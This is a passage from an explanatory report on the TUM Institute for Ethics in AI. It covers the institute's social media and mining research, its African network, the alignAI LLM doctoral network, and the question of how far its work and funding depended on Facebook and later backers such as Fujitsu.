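The second project, which the IEAI described in *Personalized AI-Based Interventions Against Online Norm Violations*, was about people who spread fake news or bully others online. Its researchers wanted to know whether automated messages could persuade these people to reconsider, and whether such messages would invade their privacy. The psychologist Anna Baumert led the project with a three-year grant from the IEAI. Her team's work included comparing AI-based interventions with human ones, according to the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods' *Anna Baumert and Julia Sasse receive grant for interdisciplinary research on ethics*. Niklas Cypris,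 a researcher on the team, gave a talk on how to match replies to hate speech with the user's identity. The IEAI linked this work to content moderation, where Facebook had an obvious use for it.

This project treated users' conduct as the cause of the problem, which suits a platform better than research into whether its newsfeed rewards bad conduct. Both causes may well be real, and studying one of them is not evidence of bias.

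A third social media project, not among the six at the opening, was potentially more awkward for Facebook. Researchers on the IEAI's *Online-Offline Spillovers* project planned to manipulate how much attention participants received on social media and then observe them in a laboratory. They expected more attention to make people's political opinions more polarised, and they also asked whether it weakened people's commitment to the truth. Attention from other users is much of what Facebook offers, so finding either effect would have been bad for the company. *The Polarizing Impact of Continuous Presence on Users' Behavior*, the title of one of the project's papers, suggests that the team did find an effect on polarisation.

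According to the IEAI, the same team supervised a master's thesis on how people respond physically to using Facebook. This is the clearest example of work at the institute that examined its donor's own product, though a student wrote it.

### Corrigan's briefs, papers and African network

Corrigan's own research was further from Facebook's business. Her work came closest to the general debate on AI governance in the Research Briefs, which she edited. For the anniversary issue, *AI Ethics* (2020), the IEAI asked 19 experts six broad questions, including why AI ethics matters, what policymakers overlook and what universities can contribute. It chose the experts from its project leaders, network partners and guest speakers, and six of them worked at TUM. The answers therefore show what people around the institute thought rather than the views of the field as a whole.

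They mainly complained about the gap between principles and practice. Many thought policymakers understood too little about AI and wrote guidelines too abstract for developers to use. They also faulted engineers for looking for ethical rules they could code while losing touch with colleagues who studied harder dilemmas. Stefaan Verhulst of New York University pointed out that regulating AI companies locally could change how they design technology globally.

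Markus Lienkamp, a car engineer at TUM, credited academics with "independence of interests" as well as practical competence. The brief's conclusions also describe independent research centres as well placed to advance the field, but include nothing on how company funding might affect them. The omission is surprising because the institute had spent its first year defending such funding, although the questionnaire had no question about it.

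Corrigan's work on mining combined her earlier interest in natural resources with AI. *The Use of AI in the Mining Industry* (Corrigan and Laye, 2022) starts from the growing demand for metals such as copper and cobalt, which new energy technologies need. Corrigan and Svetlana Ikonnikova of TUM's management school later reviewed existing uses of AI in a journal article, *A review of the use of AI in the mining industry* (2024). They asked how companies could extract these minerals with more benefit to sustainability and less harm to people and the environment, and presented AI as one way to do so.

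The mining project was meant to produce guidelines and suggested practices for using AI in "multi-objective optimization", according to the IEAI's *The Potential for AI in the Extractive Industries to Promote Multi-objective Optimization*, which lists Corrigan as one of three principal investigators. The term means looking for decisions that do well on several goals at once. If one plan for a mine is cheaper and another uses less water, software can calculate the cost of each litre saved, but people still have to decide what the water is worth, and the villagers downstream may disagree with the company. The project's approach to governance relies on practical guidance for a particular industry, which is compatible with binding law but isn't an argument for it.

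She also helped found the Responsible AI Network – Africa (RAIN-Africa), which began in 2020 as a partnership with Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology (KNUST) in Ghana. Her co-founders were Lütge, the TUM doctoral student Laud Ammah and Jerry Kponyo, a professor at KNUST, according to the TUM magazine Faszination Forschung (2023). The network's premise, according to the IEAI's *Responsible AI Network Africa (RAIN-Africa)*, is that the same AI system can affect societies differently, so researchers need to study it where people use it.

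The network held its first online workshop on 28 May 2020. The IEAI's notice, *RAIN-Africa could not have been launched at a better time…*, calls Corrigan the institute's "Scientific Coordinator", so she may have become executive director later than her biographies suggest. In April 2022 she and Kponyo moderated a workshop where researchers from Ghana, Uganda and Burkina Faso presented their work, KNUST reported. At another workshop, on farming, the speakers stressed that developers must consider whether farmers have a steady internet connection, according to the IEAI's *AI and the future of African agriculture*.

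Corrigan took part in at least one public discussion about research funding. At a German UNESCO commission workshop on ethical AI in Africa, she sat on a panel about how German and European funders could give better support. The IEAI summarised the main points as flexible funding, stronger partnerships and lasting personal contacts. It did not attribute these points to individual speakers, and they concern development and research funders, so they are not evidence of her views on funding from companies.

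The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab also lists her as a co-editor of its AI & Human Rights Index, a reference work on how AI affects human rights. Overall, her work suggests she is interested in how AI affects particular communities, especially in poorer countries.

### alignAI

alignAI, the doctoral network that Corrigan coordinated with Auxane Boch, brought the institute back to a technology that large companies sell to everyone. The EU allocated more than €3.5 million to five partners for 13 doctoral candidates over 36 months, according to the IEAI. These partners are TUM, the technical universities of Eindhoven and Denmark, the Danish health region Region Hovedstaden and Israel's Technion. Two Swiss institutions added four more candidates, for a total of 17. The project runs from September 2024 to August 2028, according to the Idiap Research Institute's *value-ALIGNed socio-technical systems using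 large-language models (LLMs)*.

The candidates study three uses of large language models (LLMs): education, mental health and news. Nine of them work on a single use each, presumably three per use, and the other eight work on questions that affect all three. The project "twins" those of the nine who come from the social sciences and humanities with those from technical fields, though CORDIS, the EU's research database, has no explanation of how nine people form pairs. The twinning resembles the paired teams that the institute required for its first projects.

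The alignAI researchers use "alignment" in a broad sense. In technical AI safety, it usually means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, and the main worry is a capable model that pursues something else. The alignAI researchers also have to work out which human values a model should serve. According to CORDIS, their work is based on two principles, explainability and fairness. Explainability lets people understand why a model gave an answer, which helps them oversee and audit it. Fairness includes equal access to AI applications and equal effects when AI informs decisions.

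The project description calls for LLMs that follow human values and also respond to individual preferences. The two can conflict, because a reader may prefer news that confirms a prejudice, while a democracy needs people to see at least some news that doesn't. Facebook's newsfeed has the same problem, so the project's findings on news could matter to Meta. However, the media company in the project is DPG Media, a publisher, and none of the partners is a social media platform.

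At the official launch in May 2025, the doctoral candidates presented topics including designing tools with vulnerable groups, legal limits on models, and resistance to deliberate attacks, which is the closest of the three to technical AI safety. According to the IEAI, Urs Gasser, one of the TUM supervisors, warned there that ethical standards and reports were multiplying while implementation and enforcement lagged behind. His warning is useful to the institute itself, because its first aim is to write guidelines.

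In a video interview about alignAI, Corrigan discussed why the team designed the project as it did, how it evaluates progress and what risks it faces, according to the IEAI. The institute's written summary does not include her answers. At the launch, she and Boch had emphasised the project's range of disciplines and countries.

### How much of the research concerned Facebook

The IEAI's *Current Research Projects* page, last edited in April 2024, names 15 projects in two overlapping lists. Adding alignAI and the opening projects missing from that page brings the total to about 20. Three of these, on firestorms, interventions and offline effects, are mainly about social media. None of the titles mentions Facebook, Meta or content ranking. The institute lists finished projects separately, so the true total may be higher.

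The share of social media projects fell in the IEAI's second large funding round. The institute awarded more than €1.3 million over three years to seven projects, on subjects such as schools, law, mining and city traffic, and none of their titles mentions social media. If a third of the suitable proposals had been about social media, as in the first round, there would have been about a 6% chance that seven picked at random included none. Chance alone is therefore a slightly unlikely explanation, but the one-third figure comes from only six projects, so the calculation isn't very reliable.

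The change also has plausible explanations unrelated to Facebook. The institute had already funded three projects on social media and may have wanted to cover other fields. Researchers proposed their own topics, and the second round brought in 15 new principal investigators from TUM, who may have had different interests.

The project descriptions at most criticise platforms in general, and none of the three about social media accuses Facebook of anything by name. On the firestorms page, the researchers wrote that algorithms can "produce and reinforce new dynamics" on social media, which applies to Facebook and all its competitors.

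The count shows that Facebook's money didn't keep the institute away from social media altogether. It doesn't show whether the money reduced such research, which would require a comparison with similar institutes that Facebook didn't fund. If about 15% of their projects were also about social media, the Munich figure would be unremarkable.

Titles are also only a rough guide to content. The 2019 project on regulation could have recommended rules that bind Facebook, and the title "Undistorted Technological Mediation" does not make its subject clear. The best evidence would be the proposals the selection committee rejected and its reasons, though these would not show whether researchers had avoided proposing studies of Facebook because it seemed unwise.

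### Who paid after Facebook

Facebook's gift seems to have paid for most of the early work. In *Announcing the Release of the IEAI 2020 Annual Report*, Lütge put the funding awarded for AI ethics research at more than €2.7 million. If the €1.3 million for the seven later projects was additional, and Facebook's gift covered both amounts, project grants used about €4 million of the €6.5 million gift.

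Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company, was an important second backer. In January 2022, TUM announced that Fujitsu would support research on the transparency and accountability of AI (TUM, 2022). The institute had therefore found another company while Facebook's five-year commitment still had at least two years to run. It is unclear how much Fujitsu paid, and therefore whether its money could have replaced Facebook's.

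The Fujitsu project aimed to produce an accountability framework, a scheme for deciding who answers for an AI system and its results. According to the IEAI, the researchers worked out the concept in the first year and then continued the collaboration to make it more useful to developers. Fujitsu took part in the research, which gave it a more direct role in the content than Facebook had claimed for itself. Fujitsu's *Toward AI safety and its trustworthy materialization* describes a jointly proposed framework "that leads to industrial growth" while respecting ethical principles. The project made the institute less dependent on Facebook but did not reduce its dependence on the technology industry.

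IBM gave at least part of its support through the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, which it runs with an American university. According to the IEAI's *News*, the lab agreed to fund researcher Franziska Poszler's project on artificial moral advisers, AI systems that help people with moral decisions.

Public money became more visible with alignAI, a network that began in the year Facebook's five-year term was due to end. The €3.5 million covers 13 candidates, and the institute planned to host only two of them. If the partners divided the money equally by candidate, the institute would receive about €540,000, or €180,000 a year over three years. Facebook's gift averaged €1.3 million a year. The institute may receive extra money for coordinating the network, but alignAI alone could not replace Facebook's funding.

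The institute's list of "past and current" supporters also includes the German research ministry, the reinsurer Munich Re and the testing company TÜV SÜD. The IEAI adds that TUM and the Bavarian government support its work. It gives no amounts or dates, so the list doesn't show how much of the budget is public or what the research ministry paid for.

Meta is also on that list, but the wording doesn't show whether it is a past or current supporter. A search found no announcement of a second grant. It is also unclear whether Meta paid the first grant in full, as the contract reportedly allowed it to stop after $1.5 million. In December 2023, TUM joined the AI Alliance, a group launched by IBM and Meta to promote open-source AI (TUM, *Trustworthy AI*, 2023). This links Meta to the university but isn't evidence that Meta funded the institute.

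Meta probably did not renew its support on a scale close to the original. If critics were right that it was paying for publicity, it would have had little reason to renew without announcing it.
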